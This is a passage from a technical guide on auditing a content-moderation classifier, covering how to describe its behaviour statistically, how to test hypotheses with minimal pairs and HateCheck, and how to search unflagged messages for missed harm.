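Checking the candidates more than tripled accuracy, but even the best version was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time on these deliberately difficult problems. Today's language models are much stronger than those in the 2022 and 2023 studies and would probably do better.

For a classifier, the choice of which sets to compare matters as much as the goal. Half of the flagged messages in the example are harmful, but only 0.03% of the unflagged ones are, so comparing the two sets may show only that flagged messages are more abusive. More specific comparisons are more informative, but most need labels.

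| Set A | Set B | What a difference may reveal | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Unflagged | Anything that goes with high scores, including harm itself | No |
| Just above the threshold | Just below it | Cues that tip a borderline decision | No |
| Flagged harmless messages | Unflagged harmless messages | Cues the classifier overweights | Yes |
| Missed cases | Flagged harmful messages | Kinds of harm the classifier overlooks | Yes |

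D5 similarly compared two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It found that the texts only the second model got right had an informal tone more often than those only the first got right.

Validity can be low for a rare cue even when that cue strongly predicts a flag. A slur that appears in 3% of flagged messages and almost no unflagged ones would have a validity of only 0.03, less than the 0.05 for "you", although nearly every message containing the slur is flagged. Investigators should therefore also compare the share of messages flagged with and without each feature, as in the previous section.

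The automatic ratings can also overstate differences. D5 produced 3,296 descriptions from 675 real problems, and Zhong and colleagues paid people to check 21 of the more promising ones. For all five that they discuss in detail, the human ratings showed a smaller difference than the automatic ones. The difference in informal tone, for instance, was 24 percentage points in the automatic ratings and 8 in the human ratings. An investigator can guard against this by rating a small sample of messages by hand for each description worth pursuing.

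### Using features from sparse autoencoders

A newer approach starts from a ready-made list of possible features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder (described in the previous section) on text embeddings. They use a statistical method to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline, and a language model then describes each selected feature in words. The outcome could also be a classifier's score, and the method would then need no labels of harm.

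On artificial data, this method recovered the known answers better than the alternatives did, by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing that recent language-model methods need. Needing less computing is useful because checking 60 descriptions against a million messages with a language model would take 60 million judgments.

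*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers control for factors they already know about. For example, if long messages tend to score higher, an investigator could ask which features predict the score among messages of similar length.

The descriptions can still be poor. In this 2026 paper, the language model writes them by contrasting the texts where a feature is strongest with texts where it is absent. As the previous section explained, descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to miss weaker ones. Description quality varied in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used such features to compare AI models' answers. One description was clear and easy to check, and concerned asking the user for more context, which Grok-4 did 45.6 percentage points more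 often than GPT-5. Another referred to answers that put punctuation marks at the end of a sentence, phrase or block of code, which describes almost any answer.

The list of features also depends partly on chance. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features. A sensible precaution is to repeat the process with a second autoencoder and give priority to descriptions that appear both times.

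### Why many candidates produce false discoveries

Statistical tests often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This threshold is reasonable for one description chosen in advance. If software proposes 60 worthless descriptions and the investigator tests them all, about three will pass by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

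The description that scores best will also look better than it is. Suppose each of the 60 descriptions fits 30% of flagged messages and 30% of unflagged ones, and the investigator checks them on 200 messages of each kind. The best of the 60 will typically show a difference of about 11 percentage points, even though the true difference is zero.

A held-out split avoids this exaggeration. The investigator randomly divides the messages into two halves, uses one to generate and rank descriptions, and measures the chosen descriptions on the other. In the example, each half would have 700 flagged messages. A description that ranked first only by luck has an expected difference of zero on the second half, because those messages played no part in choosing it. The investigator should remove near-copies before splitting, or the same message could appear in both halves and seem to confirm a pattern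 it helped to create.

If only one description goes forward to the second half, it needs no further correction. If several do, some may again pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery to at most 5% by dividing the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a description needs a p-value below 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real difference. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which uses AI agents to propose hypotheses, counts its significant findings with the Bonferroni correction.

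The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions below a chosen level, such as 10%. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

limit = rank / number of tests × 10%

The investigator finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that description and all those ranked above it. Suppose the 60 tests give these five smallest p-values, and all the others are above their limits:

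| Rank | p-value | Limit | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0033 | Accept | Reject |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | Accept | Reject |
| 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0067 | Accept | Reject |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0083 | Reject | Reject |

Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice at this stage, because the investigator will test the accepted descriptions again and can tolerate a few false ones. Zhong and colleagues applied it to human ratings of D5's 21 selected descriptions, based on a held-out half of the messages, and kept 13. They had selected the 21 partly for seeming likely to pass, so a smaller proportion of all 3,296 descriptions would probably pass.

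The count of tests has to include every description the investigator tried on the second half, not only the ones worth reporting. The tests are easy to count when the hypotheses come from an autoencoder trained on outside data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which argues for formally testing large numbers of hypotheses, points out that such an autoencoder has in effect generated its hypotheses before the analysis begins.

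D5 sometimes returned the same finding twice, as with two descriptions of rude airline staff. It is best to merge such paraphrases before testing, because under Benjamini–Hochberg, five versions of one true finding would take up the first five ranks and give the next description a more generous limit than it should have. If a description fails and the investigator rewrites it after reading the second half, the new version needs a fresh set of messages, because the old ones helped shape it.

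## How can a guess about the classifier be tested?

An investigator's description of a classifier will usually fit the messages it was written to explain, so it's more informative to test whether it predicts scores the investigator hasn't seen. The investigator can use it to predict the scores of other messages in the collection, or write new messages that differ in a single feature and see how the score changes.

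### Guessing the scores of fresh messages

1. Write down the hypothesis precisely enough for somebody else to use, such as "messages with a violent word score above 0.5, whatever they mean".
2. Draw fresh messages from every score band, leaving out any that helped to form the hypothesis.
3. Give the hypothesis and the unscored messages to a colleague or a language model, and ask for a guess at each score.
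4. Have another colleague, or a separate run of the model, guess without the hypothesis, knowing only that the scores come from a content classifier.
5. Compare both sets of guesses with the real scores.

Step 4 provides the baseline. People can guess the scores fairly well without any hypothesis, since most recognise a death threat and expect a content classifier to score it highly. Suppose their guesses have a correlation of 0.60 with the real scores, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. If guesses made using the hypothesis have a correlation of 0.62, the hypothesis has added almost nothing, even if it easily beats the random controls described in "Why can the highest-scoring examples mislead?".

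Rival hypotheses often lead to the same prediction for a message, so only the messages where their predictions differ help to choose between them. Suppose one hypothesis is that the classifier flags violent words and the other is that it flags threats, and the investigator uses each to predict which of 200 messages it flagged. The predictions agree on 170 messages and are right for 160 of them. On the other 30, the violent-word hypothesis is right 24 times and the threat hypothesis 6 times. Their overall accuracies of 92% and 83% look fairly close, but on those 30 messages their accuracies are 80% and 20%.

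### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, which automates this kind of test for explanations of neurons, the small units inside a neural network. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 first read five excerpts on which a neuron was highly active and wrote an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word or word fragment of new texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

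The method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older language model. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. An investigator can do the same with a hypothesis about a classifier.

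A high score can still be misleading. *Open source automated interpretability*, a post about testing such explanations, describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but it can get a high correlation because it covers every case where the feature is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used a stricter test, under which a neuron had to be active on all the texts that fitted its explanation and on no others. Even the most confident GPT-4 explanations had high error rates.

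Intersection over union, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* includes in its comparison of methods, penalises broad descriptions. For a classifier, it is the number of messages that are flagged and fit the description, divided by the number that are flagged or fit the description. For the two words counted earlier, "idiot" scores about 20% (560 / 2,840) and the far more common "you" about 0.15% (910 / 600,490).

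Correlation also ignores whether the guesses are too high or too low overall. Guesses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for messages that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with the scores, but with a threshold of 0.5 all three guesses are on the wrong side. The investigator should therefore also report the average size of the error and the share of messages for which the guess and the score fall on the same side of the threshold.

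Newer versions of simulation scoring are easier to apply to a classifier. In the version van der Ben and colleagues used in 2026, a language model gives each text one number from 0 to 10, much as a classifier gives each message one score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses scales with labelled levels, such as "not the described thing" and "clearly the described thing", which would probably help human guessers too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) studies image networks and calculates the correlation over all 10,000 test images, so weak and absent responses count as well as strong ones.

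### Changing one feature at a time

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one feature. It can separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together, which fresh messages can't do. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". Only the first is hateful, so a hate speech classifier should score them very differently even though the wording is almost the same.

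In other pairs, the change should make no difference. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with 34 pairs of neutral terms for social groups, swapping one term for the other in an otherwise identical sentence. Comparing error rates between groups can mislead, because the existing labels may be biased and one group's messages may include more borderline cases. Comparing scores within a pair avoids both problems. The researchers left out hateful pairs because these are much harder to write, probably since an insult aimed at one group often means something different, or nothing, when aimed at another.

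### A two-by-two test

Suppose the hypothesis is that the messaging service's classifier reacts to violent words, not to threats. Most real threats in the collection contain a violent word, so the investigator writes sets of four messages that cover every combination. One set might be:

| | With a violent word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | "I'm going to kill you tonight." | "I'm going to make sure you don't wake up tonight." |
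| Harmless | "I'm going to kill the lights tonight." | "I'm going to turn off the lights tonight." |

After scoring 25 such sets, the investigator gets these averages:

| | With a violent word | Without one | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Harmless | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| **Effect of the threat** | 0.11 | 0.15 | |

A violent word raises the average score by 0.74 to 0.78, and a threat raises it by 0.11 to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, only the violent word moves the average score from unflagged to flagged. The classifier therefore probably misses many threats that contain no violent word and flags many harmless messages that contain one.

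The results support the first half of the hypothesis, but "not to threats" is too strong. Scores can't go above 1, so a threat has little room to raise a score that is already 0.81. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they give a fairer comparison. When the four averages are converted to log-odds, the violent word adds 4.0 to 4.9 and the threat adds 1.0 to 2.0, though it is more accurate to convert every score before averaging. A better hypothesis is that the classifier responds to both, but much more strongly to violent words.

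The smaller effect could also be due to chance. The investigator can check this by calculating the effect separately in each set. Suppose the effect of a threat among messages with a violent word averages 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across the 25 sets. The standard error is 0.20 / √25, or 0.04, so the 95% range is roughly 0.03 to 0.19. This suggests a real but small effect. With only four sets, the standard error would be 0.10 and the effect could easily be zero.

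Looking at individual scores also helps. An average of 0.81 could mean that 20 harmless messages scored 0.99 and 5 scored 0.09. If those 5 all used "shoot" and the others used "kill" or "stab", the hypothesis should name those words rather than violent words in general.

The example set is also flawed because both threats contain "you" and neither harmless message does, so the apparent effect of a threat might come from that word. Adding harmless messages such as "You're going to kill it on stage tonight" would separate the two effects. Nearly every edit changes something besides the intended feature, but varied sentences are less likely to all share the same accidental change.

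### HateCheck, a larger set of tests

A functional test checks one ability of a classifier with short texts that all have the same correct answer. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for English hate speech classifiers. Eighteen cover different ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it.

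The researchers took 59 candidate abilities from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept those they could test with a single text whose correct label was clear. They excluded humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

They then wrote 3,901 test cases, most of them from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled in with seven groups in turn. Five trained annotators judged each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, so the researchers removed those cases and all others from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

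Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT that they trained on different collections of tweets, named Davidson and Founta after their creators. The others were commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, which they tested in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got right on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
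|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Slurs used hatefully | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
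| Neutral statements that name a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Related tests are most useful when compared. Perspective flagged all the hateful cases with swearing but only 2% of the harmless cases with swearing, so it wasn't simply reacting to swear words. With slurs, however, it flagged 66% of the hateful uses and about 72% of the reclaimed ones, and none of the four systems flagged hateful uses more often than reclaimed ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests may not contain the same slurs in the same proportions, but it suggests that the systems were responding to the slurs themselves rather than to how people used them.

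Even a single test can hide differences between slurs. Perspective got every reclaimed use of three slurs wrong, but correctly classified 73% of the reclaimed uses of another.

SiftNinja flagged only 9% of the hateful cases. It passed most of the harmless tests, including 96.2% of those on negated hate, because it flagged very little.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

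### How current systems do

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran newer systems on HateCheck and on two collections of real online posts. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna are general language models, and CoPE is a moderation model trained to apply a written policy. Jev, Laya and Decider are decision models, which choose from a list of answers. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

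| System | HateCheck | Measuring Hate Speech (YouTube, Reddit, Twitter) | HateXplain (Twitter, Gab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.682 | 0.776 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.691 | 0.677 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.691 | 0.738 |
| CoPE | 0.936 | 0.676 | 0.641 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.801 | 0.677 |
| Laya | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.733 |

Perspective's 2020 results work out to a macro-F1 of about 0.70, so the best systems have improved a lot on these tests. But HateCheck is a poor guide to how they do on real posts. Decider was far behind the leaders on HateCheck but well ahead of them on Measuring Hate Speech. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since each dataset defines hate speech differently.

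The newer systems may also have seen HateCheck during training, because it has been public for years. Paschalides and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, had the same problem with three older language models. Flan-T5 was the only one they could be sure hadn't trained on the test cases. An investigator can reduce this risk by writing new sentences for the same 29 abilities.

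A high overall score can hide complete failure on one type of case. HateCheck has only 81 cases of reclaimed slurs, so a system that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a macro-F1 of 0.974, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's errors are probably more spread out, but the overall score isn't enough to confirm this.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs using 300 texts, each containing one of three slurs. About half came from Twitter, and most of the rest came from a collection of texts people had written to fool classifiers. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study tested four moderation systems from 2024 and four general language models, and included Perspective, which is now being withdrawn, for comparison. Agreement with the annotators was low throughout (Cohen's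 kappa between −0.10 and 0.30).

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of the slur and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts were almost no help in distinguishing the two. This may be partly because it was designed to check conversations with AI systems, not social media posts. The annotators also had an advantage over all the systems, because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and a classifier given only the text lacks that information.

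ShieldGemma, another of the moderation systems, reads a written policy along with each text, so Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average score fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06) as well as for reclaimed ones (by 0.13). Chance and Chang conclude that the change mainly lowered scores overall and made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse. The larger drop for reclaimed uses may mean that it also got slightly better at telling the two uses apart.

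### Are written messages too artificial?

Results from invented messages may not carry over to real ones. HateCheck's cases average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Annotators could mark a case as unrealistic but rarely did. One annotator marked 23 of the cases, and no case was marked twice. This is good evidence that the sentences make sense, but not that people often write them.

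Unnatural text is a bigger problem when software does the editing. Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a score by scoring many versions of a text with different words removed or masked. Many of those versions aren't normal sentences, and a classifier may respond to them oddly. SHAP also needs so many requests that testing two of the services took two weeks of continuous querying.

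A better approach is to start from real messages, change as little as possible, and ask readers whether the results sound natural. The investigator should also make some edits that aren't expected to matter, such as changing "lights" to "lamps". If those edits typically move the score by 0.10, an effect of 0.11 from the edit being tested is little evidence for the guess.

The investigator can also check the guess against the collection. Suppose 5,000 of the 1,000,000 messages contain one of the violent words from the two-by-two test, and nearly all of them are harmless. If they averaged 0.81, as the invented messages did, at least 62% of them, or about 3,100, would have to score 0.5 or more. The classifier flags only 1,400 messages in the whole collection, so the invented messages can't be typical of real ones. The investigator would then need to find out how they differ.

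### What failing and passing leave open

A failed functional test shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters. Unlike any real platform, HateCheck has roughly two hateful cases for every harmless one and equal numbers for each group. Perspective failed on 96% of negated hate, which would matter a lot on a site full of arguments about racism but hardly at all on a gardening site.

The investigator can count how often the pattern occurs in real messages. Suppose 600 messages contain one of the violent words, the classifier flags 450 of them, and readers judge 300 of those harmless. Violent words then appear in 300 of the classifier's 700 false positives, or 43%. The two-by-two test suggests that the words caused many of these errors, and the count shows roughly how common such errors are. Threats without violent words are harder to count because a keyword search would miss them,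 so the investigator has to look for them among the unflagged messages.

Passing a test shows even less. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result reveals only the absence of a particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck to supplement real test data. The number of cases matters too. If a classifier gets 20 independent cases right, its true failure rate on similar messages could still be as high as about 14%. Many HateCheck tests have 140 cases, but a test that reaches 140 by putting seven group names into each of 20 templates has only 20 different sentences. If the group name makes little difference to the score, such a test is not much stronger than one with 20 cases.

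A test that the classifier passes is still useful if the investigator expected it to fail. If someone explains a classifier's errors by claiming that it flags every message with a violent word, a few dozen harmless messages that contain one and score near 0 are enough to refute the claim. They don't show that the classifier can recognise violence reliably.

### When outputs cannot settle the matter

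Sometimes two hypotheses seem impossible to tell apart only because the investigator hasn't tried messages that would distinguish them. All 300 texts in Chance and Chang's study contain a slur, and WildGuard flagged nearly all of them. That result fits both "WildGuard flags slurs" and "WildGuard flags anything that sounds like a rude social media post". Submitting rude posts without slurs, and polite discussions of slurs, would help to decide between them.

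Other hypotheses predict the same scores as each other for every message the investigator can submit, so testing cannot tell them apart. This happens in three main situations.

- **The hypotheses differ only about the cause.** A classifier might overreact to violent words because its developers gave it a word list or because it learned the association from its training data. If both would produce the same scores, the scores can't show which is true.
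- **The difference depends on something the investigator can't change.** A platform might combine the text with the sender's history, but someone who can submit only text from a single account can't test whether the history matters.
- **The service hides the difference.** If one hypothesis predicts a score of 0.991 and the other 0.994, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.99 either way.

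Röttger and colleagues faced the first of these problems when they tried to explain the failures on HateCheck. A system might do badly on negated hate because its training data contained too few examples of it, or because its design couldn't represent negation well enough. Their two BERT models had the same design but different training data, and they failed in different places, which suggests the data was at least part of the explanation. They could make this comparison because they had trained both models themselves, but they had no equivalent for Perspective or SiftNinja.

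An investigator looking for missed harm often doesn't need to know which of two such hypotheses is true, because both lead to the same messages. The difference matters more to someone who wants to fix the classifier, since deleting a word from a list is very different from collecting new training data. To choose between those repairs, an outsider would need information from the developer or access to the model.

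## Where should you look for harmful cases among the unflagged items?

The 300 harmful messages that the classifier missed are among 998,600 unflagged ones. At 180 messages an hour, the pace of the first reading, one person would need more than 5,500 hours to read them all. The investigator therefore has to choose what to read, and can judge a search by its yield (the number of missed cases found per message read) and its coverage (how many kinds of miss it finds).

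Suppose the misses in the example are spread like this:

| Unflagged messages | Missed cases | Messages read per miss | Misses expected in 3,000 random messages from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 60 |
| Next 88,600 | 60 | 1,477 | 2 |
| Lowest-scoring 900,000 | 40 | 22,500 | 0.13 |
| All 998,600 | 300 | 3,329 | 0.9 |

Reading 3,000 random unflagged messages takes about 17 hours and finds one miss on average, though about four times in ten it finds none. Reading 3,000 from the top group finds about 60, and reading down from the threshold in order of score may find more if the misses are concentrated near the threshold. But neither of these score-based searches can find any of the 40 confident misses in the lowest group.

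Those 40 are important because no usable threshold would reach the lowest group. The service could catch the near misses without reading anything, by lowering the threshold. Flagging the whole top group would catch 200 more harmful messages, although precision would fall from 50% to 8%. Confident misses are also more likely than near misses to reveal a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, such as abuse in a language missing from its training data.

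### Ranking by what a correction is worth

Reading the least certain decisions first treats all errors as equally worth correcting. Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani (2015), in *Utility-Theoretic Ranking for Semi-Automated Text Classification*, instead rank items by expected gain, which is the probability that the decision is wrong multiplied by the improvement from correcting it. They measure improvement in F1:

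F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example, F1 is 1,400 / 2,400, or 0.583. Correcting all 300 misses would raise it to 0.741, or 0.00052 per miss. Correcting all 700 false positives would raise it to 0.824, or 0.00034 per false positive. On average, correcting a miss therefore raises F1 about one and a half times as much as correcting a false positive.

The probabilities reverse this ranking because a flagged message has a 50% chance of being a false positive, while a message in the top unflagged group has a 2% chance of being a miss. Checking the flagged message therefore has an expected gain about 16 times higher. Someone who wants to raise F1 quickly should check the flagged messages first and may never reach the unflagged ones. An investigator looking for missed harm needs a different measure of gain, such as 10 points for finding a missed death threat and 1 for finding a missed mild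 insult.

If every miss is worth the same, ranking the unflagged messages by expected gain gives the same order as ranking them by score. The order changes when there are several categories. In a rare category with 10 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 misses, correcting one miss raises that category's F1 by 0.03 on average, nearly 60 times the gain in the example. If the goal is a high average F1 across categories, likely misses in rare categories therefore rank higher.

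Berardi and colleagues tested the method on collections with about a hundred categories each. They scored it by how much more error a reader removed by following its order than by reading at random. On a set of news stories, for a reader who checks a tenth of the items on average, it scored 109% higher than reading the least confident decisions first with one type of classifier, and 51% higher with another. On a large set of medical abstracts, it scored only 10% and 9% higher. The method assumes that a more confident decision is less likely to be wrong, so it usually leaves confident misses until last.

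### How OpenAI collected rare examples in 2022

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI chose training examples for its moderation classifier. They used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps to select the items that people label for the next version. From a large random sample of users' texts, they selected items in three ways:

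1. at random;
2. at random from the texts that scored above a set level in some category;
3. by taking the texts whose scores were closest to 0.5.

They then weighted each source in the mix by the square root of its size, so that large sources didn't crowd out small ones. A source with 100 times as many texts as another would have only ten times the weight.

One experiment ran three rounds of this process, each time choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000, and compared the results with random selection.

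| Category | Share of random texts | Share of selected texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

These figures overstate how well the process would find missed cases, because they include harmful texts that the classifier already scored highly, which the second method is meant to select. The third method selects texts scored near 0.5, so only random selection can turn up harmful texts that the classifier confidently scored as harmless. Markov and colleagues say they didn't try selecting texts for variety, because it would have taken too much computing.

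### Reports, keywords and similar messages

Some signals, such as user reports, don't depend on the classifier's score, so they can lead an investigator to harmful items that the classifier confidently scored as harmless. User reports can also reveal kinds of harm that the investigator hasn't thought of, but only if somebody sees the message and objects to it. Members of a private group who are planning to harass someone are unlikely to report each other.

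A keyword list finds only the expressions its author thought of. Words the classifier already reacts to, such as "idiot" in the example, are poor search terms because most unflagged messages that contain them are harmless. Altered spellings are more promising, since they accounted for most misses in the study of game chat described earlier. Reading 100 random messages from each set of search results gives a rough idea of which sets are worth reading further.

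The investigator can also use a public embedding model to search for messages similar to known harmful cases. In the Bluesky study described in the first section, unsafe posts were about 13 times as common among the results of such a search as in a random sample. The size of the collection probably helped, because Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 closest matches from 1.14 billion posts. A smaller collection would have fewer close matches, and the share of harmful messages would probably fall as the search reached less similar ones.

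The search also started from posts that Bluesky had already labelled, so it was best suited to finding missed examples of harm that Bluesky already recognised. Starting from known misses would find other kinds of harm, but only those the investigator already has an example of.

### Having a language model reread the unflagged messages

A language model can read every unflagged message, so that people only have to check the ones it labels harmful. This can work well, but the model's false positives may still leave people with far too many messages to check.

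*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows how serious this problem can be. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, labelled 22.3% of 1.25 million comments on news articles as toxic. Against human labels, it had a recall of 65.1% and a false positive rate of 18.8%. At those rates, it would flag about 188,000 of the unflagged messages in the example, and only 195 of those would be harmful. Reading 3,000 of the messages it flagged would find about three misses, compared with about one from reading 3,000 unflagged messages at random.

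A stronger model with a detailed policy does much better. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Bluesky's full policy, its precision was 55% and its recall was 67% on 1,000 random posts. The sample contained 27 unsafe posts, so Gemini correctly flagged 18 and wrongly flagged 15 safe ones, a false positive rate of about 1.5%. At these rates, it would flag about 15,600 of the unflagged messages in the example, including 200 of the 300 misses.

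The investigator gets the best results by combining the language model's flags with the original classifier's scores. They can read the messages the language model flagged in order of the classifier's score, starting with the highest-scoring group.

| What the investigator reads (3,000 messages) | Misses found | Confident misses found |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged messages | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random messages from the top group | 60 | 0 |
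| Random messages that Haiku flagged | 3 | 0.4 |
| Random messages that Gemini flagged | 38 | 5 |
| Messages that Gemini flagged, top group first | 176 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the first 284 or so messages contain 133 misses, because nearly half of Gemini's flags in the top group are correct. The next 1,405 contain another 40. After that, the yield drops to about one miss in 520 messages, which is still more than 40 times better than reading the lowest group at random. Reading Gemini's flags at random finds fewer misses overall but twice as many confident misses, so the best plan depends on whether the investigator cares more about yield or coverage.

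These figures are optimistic. They rest on only 27 unsafe posts, and they assume that Gemini recognises misses equally well at every score, but a message that one model misunderstands is often hard for another. Still, among the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that resembled labelled ones, Gemini found 87% of the unsafe posts, and 80% of its flags were correct.

The choice of model also matters. GPT-5.6 produced more than twice as many false positives as Gemini on the random posts. Llama Guard, which is designed for safety, had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, so a specialised safety model won't necessarily give a good second opinion on a platform's own rules.

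Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts in the benchmark cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the instructions included. At the higher rate, rereading all 998,600 unflagged messages would cost about $12,000, although short messages without images should be cheaper. Rereading only the top two groups would cost about $1,200 and cover 173 of the 176 misses in the last row of the table.

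People still have to check what the model flags, because disagreement between two systems doesn't show which one is right. In *Protect* (2025), a "teacher" model relabelled the training data for a set of safety classifiers and changed about 21% of the labels. Most of the changes cleared harmless items that had been wrongly labelled harmful, so a high rate of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier has missed many harmful cases.

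*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that samples posts every day and labels them with a language model. Risk scores from the platform's existing classifiers guide the sampling, but a low score doesn't exclude a post. The system estimates how much harmful content users see, but keeping low-scoring posts eligible is also useful when searching for missed cases, because a strict score cut-off would exclude every harmful post that the classifiers confidently rated as low-risk.

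### Searching for clusters of confident misses

If the harmful items that a classifier confidently misses have something in common, finding one should help you find others. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) based a search method on this idea in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, and it looks for errors among items the classifier has confidently put in one chosen class. To find missed harm, you would choose the "harmless" class.

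The first step divides these items into groups with similar features and similar scores. The software starts with many simple patterns, such as "contains 'nobody' and has fewer than ten words". It gives each pattern a penalty, which is lower if the items that fit it are close together, far from other groups and easy to describe. It then repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most remaining items relative to its penalty, until every item is in a group.

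The second step decides which group to read from next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays out. The method works like this:

1. Read one random item from each group.
2. Give each item a reward of 1 if it is a miss and 0 if it isn't, minus a small penalty for the effort of reading it.
3. Calculate a priority for each group and read a random item from the group with the highest priority.
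4. Update the priorities and repeat until the reading budget runs out.

Without one refinement described below, the priority is:

priority = average reward in the group + √(2 × ln(items read in total) / items read in the group)

The second term is a bonus for groups that the reader has hardly explored. Suppose a reader has checked 60 messages from three groups. Ignoring the reading penalty, the priorities are:

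| Group | Read | Misses | Average reward | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

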